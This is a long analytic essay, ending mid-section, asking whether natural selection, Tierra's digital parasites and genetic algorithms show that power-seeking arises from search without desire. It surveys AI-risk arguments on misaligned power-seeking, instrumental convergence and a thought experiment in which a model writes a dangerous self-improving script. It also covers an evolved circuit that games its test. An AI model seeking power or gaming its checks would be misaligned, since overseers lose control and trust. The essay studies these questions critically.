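# Evolution and genetic algorithms as evidence that power-seeking comes from search itself

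## What the claim says, and how a search can work without wanting anything

Tierra is a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves, mutate, and compete for memory and processor time. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program, as he describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of running time. One was a 45-instruction program that had no copying code of its own and multiplied by running its neighbours'. Later programs took over the processor of a parasite that ran their copying code, and used it to copy themselves from then on.

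Nobody designed these parasites, and nothing in Tierra wanted processor time. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence take cases like this as evidence that the tendency to take power comes from search itself, meaning the process of generating many candidates and keeping the ones that do well. If they are right, an AI system produced by a hard enough search would have the tendency whether or not anything in it had desires. The usual objection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that the hunger for power is a legacy of our own evolution, so a machine with a different origin will lack it. But natural selection has no desires either, and it produced both parasites and people who seek power. The question is how far evolution and its counterparts in software support the claim about search.

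### How selection works

*Search* means generating candidates and keeping some of them according to a *selection criterion*, which is whatever determines which candidates stay or multiply. Someone may direct the search, as when a locksmith tries one key after another, or it may happen without anyone directing it.

Natural selection is a search that nobody directs, and it happens wherever three conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who published them in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those features. Without inheritance, an individual's advantage is lost when it dies. Selection also needs new variation, or it eventually has no differences left to act on. Boudry and Friederich therefore count most computer viruses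 as a marginal case, because some spread faster than others but they do not mutate.

The conditions don't require genes or living cells. A *replicator* is anything whose copies inherit its features, so both a bacterium and a string of machine instructions qualify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who run evolution on computers. It treats such systems as real instances of evolution and notes that evolution, whether biological or digital, lacks the foresight and intention of a human inventor.

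A *genetic algorithm* is a program that improves candidate solutions by repeated scoring, copying and random change. Suppose an engineer wants a controller for a walking robot (the example comes from Lehman and colleagues, but the numbers are only illustrative). The program first generates 100 random controllers, each a list of numbers that set the timing and force of the legs. It runs every controller in a simulator and records how far the robot gets before it falls. It then picks parents, giving the controllers that went furthest the best chance, so a very good one may be picked several times and a poor one probably won't be picked at all. To make a child, the program splices together the lists of two parents and changes a few of the numbers at random. The children replace the old population, and the program scores them in turn. It stops when a controller walks far enough, or when the engineer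 decides to stop or runs out of computing time.

Unlike the engineer in this story, the loop doesn't want anything. It compares numbers and copies lists, and it would do the same if the numbers measured how fast the robot fell over.

We can call this *breeder selection*, because people set the criterion and control the copying, as horse breeders do. Tierra, by contrast, has no score. When memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray calls the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly the oldest first, though programs that commit many errors move up the queue. Selection happens only because programs that leave more copies before the reaper deletes them become common. We can call this *unsupervised selection*, because nobody sets the criterion. Ray thought the difference was decisive. He argued that only creatures that do their own copying are free to evolve ways of exploiting one another that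 no programmer would have thought to score.

"Nobody" needs a small qualification, because Ray did choose Tierra's rules, although he never specified which program should win. One setting fixes how much processor time a program gets for its length, and its value determines whether selection favors long programs or short ones.

The word *fitness* therefore has two meanings. In biology, it is expected reproductive success, the number of offspring that an individual of a given type leaves on average. In a genetic algorithm, it is a score that the program calculates for each candidate and then uses to select which ones to copy. Natural selection involves no such prior score, because biological fitness is a measure of reproduction itself.

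The choice of criterion affects whether selection favors seeking power. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* says that where space, energy or some other input to copying is limited, organisms that are better at taking what they need become more common. Taking resources is therefore very close to what the implicit criterion selects for. An engineer's score rewards it only if it raises that score. For example, a walking controller scored on distance does not walk any farther by seizing another controller's memory.

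### A worked example

Suppose two types of microbe are identical except that the first gathers a little more food, so it leaves 1.1 copies of itself for every 1.0 that its rival leaves. The first type starts as 1% of the population.

Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after $n$ generations it is $1.1^n/99$. The better gatherer passes half of the population when $1.1^n$ exceeds 99, which requires $n$ to exceed $\ln 99 / \ln 1.1$, or about 48.2. Its share is therefore 49.5% after 48 generations and 51.9% after 49. The share grows slowly at first, reaching only 2.6% after 10 generations and just under 10% after 25. It passes 99% in generation 97.

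Biologists measure selection in much the same way. For two asexual types, *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines the selection coefficient as the growth rate of the logarithm of their ratio, which here is $\ln 1.1$, or about 0.095 per generation. With a much smaller advantage of 1.01 copies for every 1.0, the same takeover still happens, but it takes 462 generations.

The process consists of two rates of copying and a ratio that one of them keeps raising. Nothing in it represents food, the rival, or winning. A process that tends to raise some measure without representing a goal or wanting anything is an *agentless optimizer*.

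The example doesn't specify how much food there is. If food is unlimited, the rival's numbers hold steady while the other type's grow, so the "takeover" is only a change in percentages. One type's growth reduces the other's numbers only when the total is fixed. The example also holds the advantage at 1.1 forever, whereas in many real populations a type's success depends on how common it already is. Selection can then lower the average fitness of the whole population, as *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* shows with a model of two types. This is one reason biologists and philosophers dispute whether evolution maximizes anything.

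### What counts as power-seeking

In the debate about AI, *power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep power because power helps with something else, so the term implies a purpose. Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* defines power roughly as anything that tends to be useful, in a given setting, to many kinds of agent with many different aims. Money and computing time would usually qualify. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives the basic argument in four claims: some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity's existence; some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals; some of those will seek power to achieve their goals; and humanity will lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe.

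The usual reason for expecting such behaviour is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same means, such as resources and survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The thesis is about agents, and Tarsney's formal version assumes an agent that ranks the possible outcomes and always takes the option with the best expected result by that ranking. Tarsney then asks what such an agent would probably do if its ranking were set at random. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth about power but may be less useful for prediction than people hope. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, to whom Tarsney is responding, are more doubtful.

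None of this involves selection, so Boudry and Friederich separate instrumental convergence from the argument from natural selection. The first predicts power-seeking from what is useful to an agent, whatever the agent's origin, and the second predicts it from a history of competition among replicators. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, though people often conflate them.

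It helps to describe what evolution has produced in words that do not presuppose a goal. Three outcomes recur in the evidence and are easy to confuse.

The clearest form of power-seeking is taking resources. A better-fed microbe does this when food is scarce, and so does any program in Tierra that uses processor time another program would have had.

Gaining control over another system is different, and the best-known example is a fungus that infects ants. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected ants in a Thai rainforest. The ants normally live about 20 metres up in the canopy. Infected ants wander among the saplings below, where convulsions make them fall and keep them from climbing back. Around noon they bite into a vein on the underside of a leaf, some 25 centimetres above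 the soil, and die there with their jaws locked. A stalk then grows out of the back of the ant's head and releases spores. Fungal cells filled the heads of the biting ants and surrounded the brain, but the researchers found none inside it.

The remaining outcome is a *scoring exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the test without doing the intended task. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who used evolutionary software to select circuits that produced an oscillating signal. One circuit was a radio instead of the oscillator they expected. It used the tracks of its own circuit board as an aerial to pick up a faint signal from nearby machines, then amplified it. The circuit used the machines' signal but took nothing from them and had no influence over them.

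A *control-seeking outcome* is a product of search that takes resources from others or gains control over another system. "Seeking" here describes an effect and implies no motive. Scoring exploits count only if they also do one of those two things. The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra is a borderline case. It runs its host's copying code on its own processor, and Ray observes that the host suffers no harm except from the extra competition, but this still counts as taking resources. A later program, the hyper-parasite, gains control over the parasite by redirecting the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite.

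### Three places to look for it

Power-seeking might be a property of a selection process, of what that process produces, or of the plan that the product carries out. Much of the disagreement over evolution as evidence comes from confusing these three.

The process here, natural selection or the loop of the genetic algorithm, takes no resources for itself and controls nobody. At most, it tends to produce things that take resources and control others.

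Some products of a search want things and others don't. The hyper-parasite is a short list of instructions. Ray writes that the parasite calls its host's code with the "expectation" that control will return to it, but he is speaking figuratively, since 45 instructions can't expect anything. Human beings are also products of natural selection, and they do expect and want things. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* points out that organisms need not want to spread their genes, because evolution gave them a flexible set of nearer goals. So a process without wants can produce a creature that has them, and when a king conquers his neighbour, he does want something, even though the process that produced him did not.

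The plan is the least familiar of these places. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a language model that has no wants and makes no plans of its own. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short script that would ask the model for ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. If the user ran the script, the essay argues, the result could grow into a dangerous, self-improving system. Here training is the process, the model is the product, and the danger lies in the script, which the model wrote because it was a good answer to the question. This thought experiment shows where power-seeking could arise but gives no evidence that it does. Rob Bensinger has similarly argued that most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous whoever executes them. Alex Turner disputes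 this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*.

### The argument, and what its last step adds

People more often mention the analogy with evolution in passing than defend it. In the comments on Carlsmith's draft report, a reader whom Carlsmith addresses as Koen wrote of "a whole body of work" showing that "evolved systems are often power-seeking". Koen was making the hopeful point that engineers can design systems that avoid this, and thought Carlsmith had paid too little attention to their work. Carlsmith agreed that systems that emerge from evolution or search are more dangerous, and asked which body of work Koen meant. Koen cited Turner's mathematical work on AI agents and an older argument by analogy from Stephen Omohundro, but admitted to thinking mainly of the literature on kings and empires. Finally, Koen added that bacteria and plants also tend to consume everything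 available unless something such as a predator holds them in check.

Of these examples, only the bacteria and the plants have power without desire, because kings want things and Turner's results concern agents that pursue a reward. The bacteria and plants consume resources, which falls well short of controlling anyone.

Set out in full, the argument that power-seeking comes from search runs like this:

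1. Natural selection and genetic algorithms want nothing.
2. They have yielded control-seeking outcomes.
3. So a control-seeking outcome does not require a process that wants anything.
4. So power-seeking is a property of search.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise if it covers only the loop and not the engineer. The fungus establishes the premise about outcomes for natural selection, and the hyper-parasite establishes it for Tierra. That premise is less secure than it looks for genetic algorithms with an engineer's score, because the famous cases tend to resemble the radio, which passed for an oscillator but did not gain control of anything. Still, one good case is enough to establish the intermediate conclusion that the process doesn't need to want anything. This refutes the idea that a dangerous product must have a malicious maker.

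The final step makes a stronger claim, about what search tends to do, and examples of what search has done cannot establish that by themselves. Ten coin tosses come up all heads about once in a thousand tries without anyone wanting it, and this doesn't show that coins tend to land heads. To establish a tendency, we need to know how often control-seeking outcomes appear among everything that searches have produced, including the many gaits and circuits that worked without producing an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a set of greatest hits, so their collection shows what search can produce but is a poor guide to what it usually produces.

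Whether search produces parasites also depends on the environment. Parasites could evolve in Tierra because a program there may read and execute its neighbour's code, though not overwrite it. If Ray had blocked execution too, the 45-instruction program would have left no offspring, even with the same mutation and selection. Ray says that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relations between creatures are possible, including parasitism. The case therefore supports only a conditional claim, that search is liable to produce parasites where resources are scarce and programs can execute each other's code. Those conditions may well hold in many places, and the conditional claim may be worrying enough.

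The change of wording from "control-seeking outcome" to "power-seeking" also matters. The AI-risk argument is about systems that seek power *in order to* achieve something, and such systems are frightening partly because they would look for another route if somebody closed the first. The fungus gives no sign of doing this. Hughes and colleagues describe the infected ants' behaviour as stereotyped, and the pairing of fungus and host as highly specific. A defender of the argument can answer that the flexibility exists but is spread over generations. In Tierra, some programs evolved immunity to the parasites, and some parasites then evolved a way around it. This is a fair answer and probably the best available, but it places the search for new routes in the evolutionary process and leaves each parasite as rigid as before. It therefore does not show that the products of search seek power in the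 sense the AI-risk argument needs.

Evolution also doesn't match instrumental convergence, which is a claim about many different goals, because natural selection has only ever applied one criterion, leaving more copies. Even a million lineages that grab resources only show what happens under that criterion, which comes close to rewarding the acquisition of resources directly. Genetic algorithms are a better test, because engineers have given them many kinds of scores that include neither survival nor resources. If power-seeking is a property of search, then controllers and circuits evolved for such unrelated scores should show some tendency to take processor time or gain control of the machine that tests them, beyond any tendency to cheat on the score.

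## Observations of plants, cells and genes that take resources

Few people think that a tree, a tumour or a stretch of DNA wants anything. That makes them better evidence about search than most animals, because a wolf that defends its territory may well want the territory. Some trees, tumours and genes take resources from others, using traits that selection built up over many generations. Many lineages have also done well by taking less, or by losing the traits that let them take resources, and they are just as relevant to whether power-seeking comes from search itself.

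### Trees and roots

The tallest known living tree, a coast redwood in California, is about 116 metres high. Most of its mass is wood, which catches no light. A hectare receives the same sunlight whether the leaves hang at 2 metres or at 100, so a forest of short trees could catch about as much light and put the resources saved on wood into seeds.

Such a forest would evolve to be taller. A mutant slightly taller than its neighbours would shade them, and it would leave more offspring as long as the benefit of the extra light outweighed the resources used to grow the extra wood. Once its descendants filled the forest, no tree would shade its neighbours more than before, but every tree would have to grow a longer trunk. A still taller mutant would then have the same advantage, and the trees would keep getting taller until the resources needed for another metre of trunk outweighed the benefit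 of the extra light.

Trees grow tall partly because of competition with their neighbors, but height also helps them scatter seeds and keep their leaves away from browsing animals. Models can isolate the effect of competition. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* simulated a stand of trees whose crown shapes could evolve. The evolved shape was always far from the one that would have produced the most growth, because competition for light forced the trees to grow large trunks, which take a lot of resources to build. University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* uses the term "competitive overinvestments" for this kind of resource use, which an individual needs to keep up with its competitors but which can make the group less productive.

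Even in theory, plants don't always gain by growing taller. In the model in *A tree's quest for light*, a young tree under a thin enough or high enough canopy does better to widen its crown and stay underneath. Small plants can also hold off larger ones by releasing harmful chemicals, so *A signal of competitive dominance in mid-latitude herbaceous plant communities* treats a species' maximum height as the outcome of a game with several possible strategies.

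Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, grew soybeans in a glasshouse. "Owners" each had their own soil, while "sharers" grew in pairs with twice the space and nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same. The sharers grew 85% more root, but the owners produced 30% more seed by weight. Total plant mass did not differ, so the sharers had in effect grown root in place of seed. The owners produced more seed because they had slightly more pods per plant (8.70 vs. 7.66), more seeds per pod (1.87 vs. 1.72) and heavier seeds (0.205 vs. 0.195 grams).

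The researchers had predicted this from game theory, and Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructs their model with explicit numbers. A plant takes up nutrients in proportion to its share of the roots in the soil, and it pays a cost for every root it grows. Let $x$ be the amount of root in one pot's worth of soil, $H(x)$ the nutrients that this much root extracts, and $C(u)$ the cost to a plant of growing an amount $u$. If $N$ identical plants share $N$ pots' worth of soil, each does best for itself by adding roots until

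$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{H(x)}{x}+\frac{1}{N}\cdot H'(x)=C'(u).$$

The term $H'(x)$ is what one more unit of root adds to the total extracted. For a plant growing alone, $N$ is 1 and only this term remains, so the plant stops growing roots when a new one adds no more than the plant uses to grow it. The term $H(x)/x$ is the average amount that a unit of root collects. It is larger than $H'(x)$ because the soil gives diminishing returns, and part of it is nutrients that a neighbour's roots would otherwise have absorbed. With neighbours present, a new root therefore brings its plant more than it adds to the total.

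With Cabal's parameters, a plant's best amount of root rises from 2.62 units alone to 3.02 with one neighbour and 3.40 when ten plants share. Putting these amounts back into the equations gives each plant a net gain of 0.340, 0.333 and 0.313 respectively, so sharing costs everyone about 2% and 8%. (Cabal prints much steeper losses for the shared cases, but they do not follow from the printed equations.)

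Critics objected that sharers had more room, since an owner's roots stop at the wall of one pot while a sharer's can spread through two. Plants tend to grow more root when they have more room, so the extra root might be a response to space rather than to the neighbour. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to remove this difference in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* (2021) by growing two plants in each divided pot, with 4.5 litres of soil per plant. In half the pots the divider was a plastic film that blocked everything, and in the other half it was a fine mesh that stopped roots but let water and nutrients through. The soybeans behind mesh grew no more root than those behind film, and they produced as much seed. The sunflowers behind mesh grew slightly less root, if anything.

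Cabal replies that the mesh removes the competition as well as the confound. Nutrients cross a mesh only if one side has less of them, and two identical plants deplete their sides equally, so neither takes anything from the other. On this reading, the mesh experiment tests whether soybeans react to some chemical sign of a neighbour, and they don't. Cabal also defends the original control, arguing that the single pot was there to estimate the best root density for a given amount of soil, and that the shared pots exceeded this density.

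This reply answers the objection about the mesh well, and Chen and colleagues accept that incomplete sharing may explain their result. It answers the objection about space less well, because the original experiment still doesn't rule out that soybeans grow roots in proportion to the space they can reach. The effect also isn't general. Chen and colleagues list oat, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as species that did not grow excess roots, and they report that experiments disagree about pea and common bean.

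Cabal claims that a plant will overgrow if it responds only to the returns from its own roots and cannot detect its neighbours. To avoid the waste, it would have to detect how much its neighbours were gaining, which takes more elaborate machinery. This is the most useful part of the dispute for the argument about search because, if Cabal is right, the simplest growth rule already takes too much of a shared resource, so it is restraint that needs explaining.

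### Tumours as evolving populations of cells

A tumour evolves inside a single body. Its cells differ through mutation, pass their mutations to their daughter cells, and divide at different rates, which is all that selection requires. The cancer researcher Peter Nowell set out this view in 1976. Selection favours cells that leave more descendants in that body, even though this can reduce the body's chances of reproducing.

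*The Hallmarks of Cancer* (Hanahan and Weinberg, 2000) lists six abilities that most cancers acquire. Their cells grow without outside signals, ignore signals to stop, evade programmed death, divide without limit, recruit blood vessels and invade other tissues. A later version added changes in energy use and escape from the immune system.

Cancer cells usually evade death by losing a mechanism that would kill them. A cell with badly damaged DNA normally destroys itself, and a protein named p53 is one of the main triggers. About half of human tumours carry mutations in the gene for p53. A cell with a broken trigger can't respond to the signal to die, so it can keep dividing after its neighbours have died.

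Tumours take resources by recruiting blood vessels. Oxygen reaches only 100 to 200 micrometres from a capillary, so a clump of cells without its own vessels stops growing at a millimetre or two across. Cells short of oxygen release a signalling protein, VEGF, which makes nearby vessels sprout towards them. Healthy tissue does the same when a wound heals. In a tumour, lineages that keep releasing VEGF get more blood and leave more descendants. This is a control-seeking outcome on both counts, because the tumour diverts blood that would have gone elsewhere and does so by operating the body's own system for building vessels.

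Cancer is also one of the few examples from nature where researchers have studied the lineages that did not become harmful. Martincorena and colleagues (2018) sequenced small patches of healthy oesophagus from nine donors aged 20 to 75. In the middle-aged and older donors, mutations in NOTCH1, a gene associated with cancer, affected 12 to 80% of the cells, and mutations in the p53 gene affected 2 to 37%. The clones carrying these mutations had spread by displacing neighbouring cells. Yet most people never get oesophageal cancer, and NOTCH1 mutations were several times more common in the healthy tissue than in oesophageal tumours. Mutant clones therefore routinely take a little space from their neighbours, but few go on to acquire all the hallmarks of cancer.

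### Genes that get more than their share of offspring

An animal that carries two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its offspring, but some versions reach more than half. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* defines *drive* as the process by which a genetic element raises its own transmission above the level Mendel's law predicts, and sorts the methods into three types: hindering competitors, making extra copies of itself, and moving preferentially into the cells that become eggs or sperm. Biologists often call such genes selfish or cheating, but these are figures of speech for a difference in copying rates.

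In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a set of linked genes named Segregation Distorter kills competing sperm. One of these genes, the driver, is an altered duplicate of a gene that helps move material in and out of the cell nucleus. Its target is a block of repeated DNA named Responder, and sperm with more than about 100 repeats are susceptible. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, measured the effect by counting offspring. In flies with no resistance, all of a carrier male's offspring inherited the driver, rather than the half expected under fair inheritance.

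An element with that advantage should take over, even though killing sperm makes males less fertile. But in the wild it stays below 10% of each population. To find out why, Chang and colleagues tested strains derived from flies caught in North Carolina. Of 90 strains, 88 still carried a sensitive version of the target. But in 74 of those 88, other genes weakened the drive enough that fewer than 90% of offspring inherited it, which was the researchers' threshold. (The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) One strong suppressor roughly doubled the number of offspring that driver-carrying males left, from 104 to 225, which helps explain why suppressors spread.

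The biologist Egbert Leigh had proposed an explanation for this sort of outcome, the "parliament of genes". A selfish gene harms nearly all the other genes in the organism, which are far more numerous, so a mutation that silences it is likely to arise among them and spread. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the idea into a model. Their selfish gene distorts some trait of the organism by an amount $k$, for example by skewing the sex ratio. The distortion gives the gene a transmission advantage $t$ and costs the organism a fraction $c_{\text{trait}}$ of its offspring. The gene spreads if

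$$c_{\text{trait}} < t\,(1-c_{\text{trait}}),$$

that is, if it gains more offspring through biased transmission than it loses through harm to its carrier. A suppressor with a fixed cost $c_{\text{sup}}$ spreads if $c_{\text{sup}} < c_{\text{trait}}$. In one of their settings the harm is $k/2$ and suppression costs 0.1, so any distortion above 0.2 brings on its own suppression.

Weak distorters escape suppression because they do too little harm for selection to favor silencing them. Up to a point, though, a mutant that distorts more leaves more copies, so it replaces the milder version. Distortion therefore increases past the threshold for suppression, and selection then removes the distorters. A power-seeking agent that foresaw this would stop increasing its distortion at 0.19, but selection among distorters is an optimizer without an agent and has no foresight.

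New distorters keep arising, so the trait is never quite safe. Scott and West estimate its average distortion over evolutionary time as

$$\frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S},$$

where $\theta$ is the fraction of the genome that would benefit from the distortion, and $\rho_D$ and $\rho_S$ are the rates at which distorters and suppressors arise at each location. For genes that would gain from a female-biased sex ratio in humans, they put $\theta$ at about 0.04. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is then about 4% of what an unopposed distorter would cause.

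Scott and West explicitly exclude the fruit-fly driver from their model because it benefits from killing rival sperm and gains nothing from the harm to its carrier, so there is no trait whose best value differs for it and for the other genes. The fly data and the model support the same broad idea in different ways. Suppression can also fail or take a very long time. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years without taking over.

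A gene that suppresses a selfish gene can also promote its own transmission. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a yeast gene that makes both a poison and an antidote. The poison spreads to all the spores, but the antidote stays in those that inherit the gene, so the others die. A second gene, which arose spontaneously in the laboratory, makes only an antidote, which also rescues only the spores that inherit it. This weakens the first gene's drive and gives the second gene a transmission advantage of its own.

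### Oxygen and Lotka's energy principle

Microbes had their largest effect on the planet through a new way of getting energy. Photosynthesis needs electrons, and early photosynthetic bacteria took them from substances such as hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron, which are scarce in most places. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved machinery that takes electrons from water. Water was almost unlimited, and the waste product was oxygen.

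Before about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held less than a hundred-thousandth of its present oxygen. Geologists infer this from sulphur isotopes in old rocks, which show a pattern that forms only in air almost free of oxygen and that disappears in later rocks. Oxygen damages cells that have no defences against it, so its rise may have caused a mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, but there is little direct evidence of one because microbes leave few fossils. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animal guts.

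Cyanobacteria took light and nutrients that other microbes could have used, which is ordinary resource-taking. Poisoning the surface with oxygen was a by-product, and nothing suggests that selection favoured oxygen as a weapon. This may disturb people worried about agentless optimizers more than a conquest would, because it implies that a process can remake everyone's environment without gaining control of anything.

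In 1922 the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, proposed a principle that would lead us to expect such episodes. He began with the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can do work. A species that captures more of it and uses it to preserve itself will become more common. If other species were already using that energy, the species only diverts it. But if some energy and matter are unused, a species that can tap them increases the total flowing through living things, and selection preserves that species as well. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximize energy flow through the whole system, as far as the system's constraints allow.

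That would come close to a law of power-seeking without desire, but it doesn't follow from physics alone. Physics requires organisms to have energy, but whether more energy brings more descendants depends on what the organism spends it on. A redwood, for example, spends a great deal of its energy on its trunk. Some readers still treat the idea as a law, including Bettencourt, who writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that it "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics".

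Lotka was more careful, pointing out that selection can only choose among the variants that arise, so a rule about selection is not automatically a rule about evolution. He thought that where energy was limited, the organism that used it most economically would win. He also admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" was still to be established. This makes the principle hard to test, because any failure to maximize energy flow can be blamed on a constraint that nobody had noticed. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, adds that later restatements of the principle in terms of entropy follow from it only under rather strict extra conditions.

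Supporters concede that the evidence is hard to get. In *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, Hall and McWhirter (2023) report that the ecologist Howard Odum, who developed Lotka's idea from the 1950s on, never really tested it and sometimes said a direct test might be impossible. Their main field example comes from the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico, where Hall and two colleagues predicted that net photosynthesis, the energy left after the plants' own respiration, would peak at a middle elevation. It peaked at about 800 metres. But they based the prediction on heat raising respiration near sea level and clouds reducing light higher up, and those two effects could produce a peak in between whether or not selection was maximizing anything.

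Other favourable results have a similar weakness. *Multiscale analysis of autotroph-heterotroph interactions in a high-temperature microbial community* found that the mix of microbes in hot-spring mats was consistent with maximum energy capture, but this fit was made after the fact. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production* (Briddon, Estevens and Ghedini, 2025), three species of crowded marine algae evolved to produce more net energy per cell at high density, and their maximum total volume rose by about 20%. Lotka would predict this, but all the populations were crowded, so the experiment doesn't compare evolution with and without competition.

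Some evidence suggests that competition doesn't always favor the plants that take the most resources. According to a well-supported rule in ecology, the best competitor for a scarce nutrient is the species that can survive on the least of it, which isn't necessarily the one that takes in the most energy. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, modeled competition between trees that divided their growth differently among leaves, roots and wood. The winners were neither the trees that captured the most energy nor those that drew the nutrient down to the lowest level.

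Comparisons between species also raise problems for Lotka's principle. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* describes an "equal fitness paradigm", in which species of all sizes pass the same energy per unit of body mass to the next generation, because those that produce slowly also live longer. *Are All Species Created Equal?* disputes this, partly because the paradigm assumes steady populations and most populations fluctuate. If the paradigm is even approximately right, a large energy budget is not an advantage in itself. Lotka's principle is best treated as a reasonable expectation for cases, such as that of cyanobacteria, where usable energy is untapped and a variant that can reach it happens to arise.

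### Lineages that did well with less

Adult tapeworms have no mouth or gut. They live in another animal's intestine and absorb, through their skin, food that the host has already digested. A gut would use energy without helping them, so mutants without one have more energy left for eggs. Yahalomi and colleagues reported in 2020 that *Henneguya salminicola*, a tiny relative of jellyfish that lives in salmon, has lost even its mitochondrial genome, and with it the ability to get energy from oxygen, which almost every other animal depends on.

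A parasite can evolve a simpler body while gaining control of its host's behaviour. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that infects crabs. Its larva swims and has limbs, but the adult has lost nearly everything that makes a barnacle recognizable and is little more than a pouch of eggs attached to threads that run through the crab's body. It sterilizes the crab, and even male crabs then tend the pouch as if it held their own brood.

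The bacterium *Pelagibacter ubique* is a better example of success without control. It floats free in the open ocean and lives on dissolved organic matter. When Giovannoni and colleagues sequenced it in 2005, its genome was the smallest known in any free-living cell, with about 1.3 million letters of DNA and 1,354 genes. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* has more than three times as many genes. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in the open sea, so a cell with fewer genes needs a little less of both. A small cell also has more surface area relative to its volume for absorbing food. *Pelagibacter*'s group makes up about a quarter of the ocean's microbial cells. The bacterium still takes resources, and is very good at absorbing them, but it has lost many other abilities.

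Some marine bacteria have lost a defence against hydrogen peroxide, a poison that forms in sunlit water. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea, lacks the enzyme that most microbes use to break it down. Morris, Lenski and Zinser argued in 2012 that it can do without the enzyme because neighbouring microbes remove the peroxide from the water they share. Selection favoured cells that stopped using resources to remove it themselves, so the lineage now depends on other species to survive. If selection always favoured more control over the surroundings, we would expect the opposite.

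Dormancy is a different kind of restraint, because a dormant organism leaves resources untouched that it could take now. Selection can favour this because bad years do disproportionate harm. Suppose each seed of an annual plant that sprouts leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a seed that stays dormant simply survives. If every seed sprouts, the first bad year ends the lineage. If half of them sprout, the lineage multiplies by 5.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one. One year of each multiplies it by 2.75, which averages to a factor of about 1.66 a year. The ecologist Dan Cohen worked out the general case in 1966. In an unbroken run of good years, a lineage whose seeds all sprout would easily outgrow one that keeps some dormant, so how much restraint selection favours depends on how often disaster strikes. Some seeds can stay viable for a very long time, and in 2005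 researchers in Israel germinated a date seed that was about 2,000 years old.

### What natural history can show

The plants, tumours and selfish genes show that taking resources does not require desire. Tumours and *Sacculina* show that gaining control over another system does not require it either.

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the roboticist Luc Steels published a warning about AI systems that can evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarizes it in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They cite the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence, as evidence that a system need not be clever to be dangerous. They also argue that because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that are vital to human survival. Natural history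 gives less support to this second claim. *Pelagibacter* is an extremely efficient self-replicator, but it has diverted nothing vital from people because it lives on things they don't need. The argument therefore depends mostly on how far the needs of AI systems and people overlap, and little on replication itself.

These examples would be easier to interpret with a base rate, but natural history does not supply one. Anyone looking for an example of control in nature will pick the barnacle that takes over a crab, and has no reason to mention the many barnacles that sit on rocks and filter seawater. Even the results of a complete survey would depend on what we counted. In a crowded habitat, nearly every organism uses something that another could have used, so the rate of resource-taking is close to 100% and is not very informative. The rate of gaining control over other organisms is certainly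 lower, but it would depend on whether we counted species, individuals or mutations. The oesophagus study, which comes closest to a proper survey, found that modest encroachment was common but cancer was uncommon.

All these cases also share one selection criterion, reproduction, whether of organisms, cells or genes. It led redwoods to grow tall trunks and tapeworms to lose their guts. The outcomes differ because of what each organism would have to give up to take more, and whether it would keep what it gained. Natural history therefore provides a good deal of evidence about when selection for reproduction leads to taking resources, but none about searches that select for something else.

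## Laboratory evolution of molecules, viruses and microbes

Researchers can come close to rerunning evolution under different conditions by using molecules and microbes that reproduce in minutes. Nobody can do this with the redwood to see whether it would have stayed short. In these experiments, researchers start with the same organism, change one condition, and see which variants spread. Selection is nearly unsupervised, because the researchers set the conditions but do not score the competitors.

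### Viral RNA copied from tube to tube

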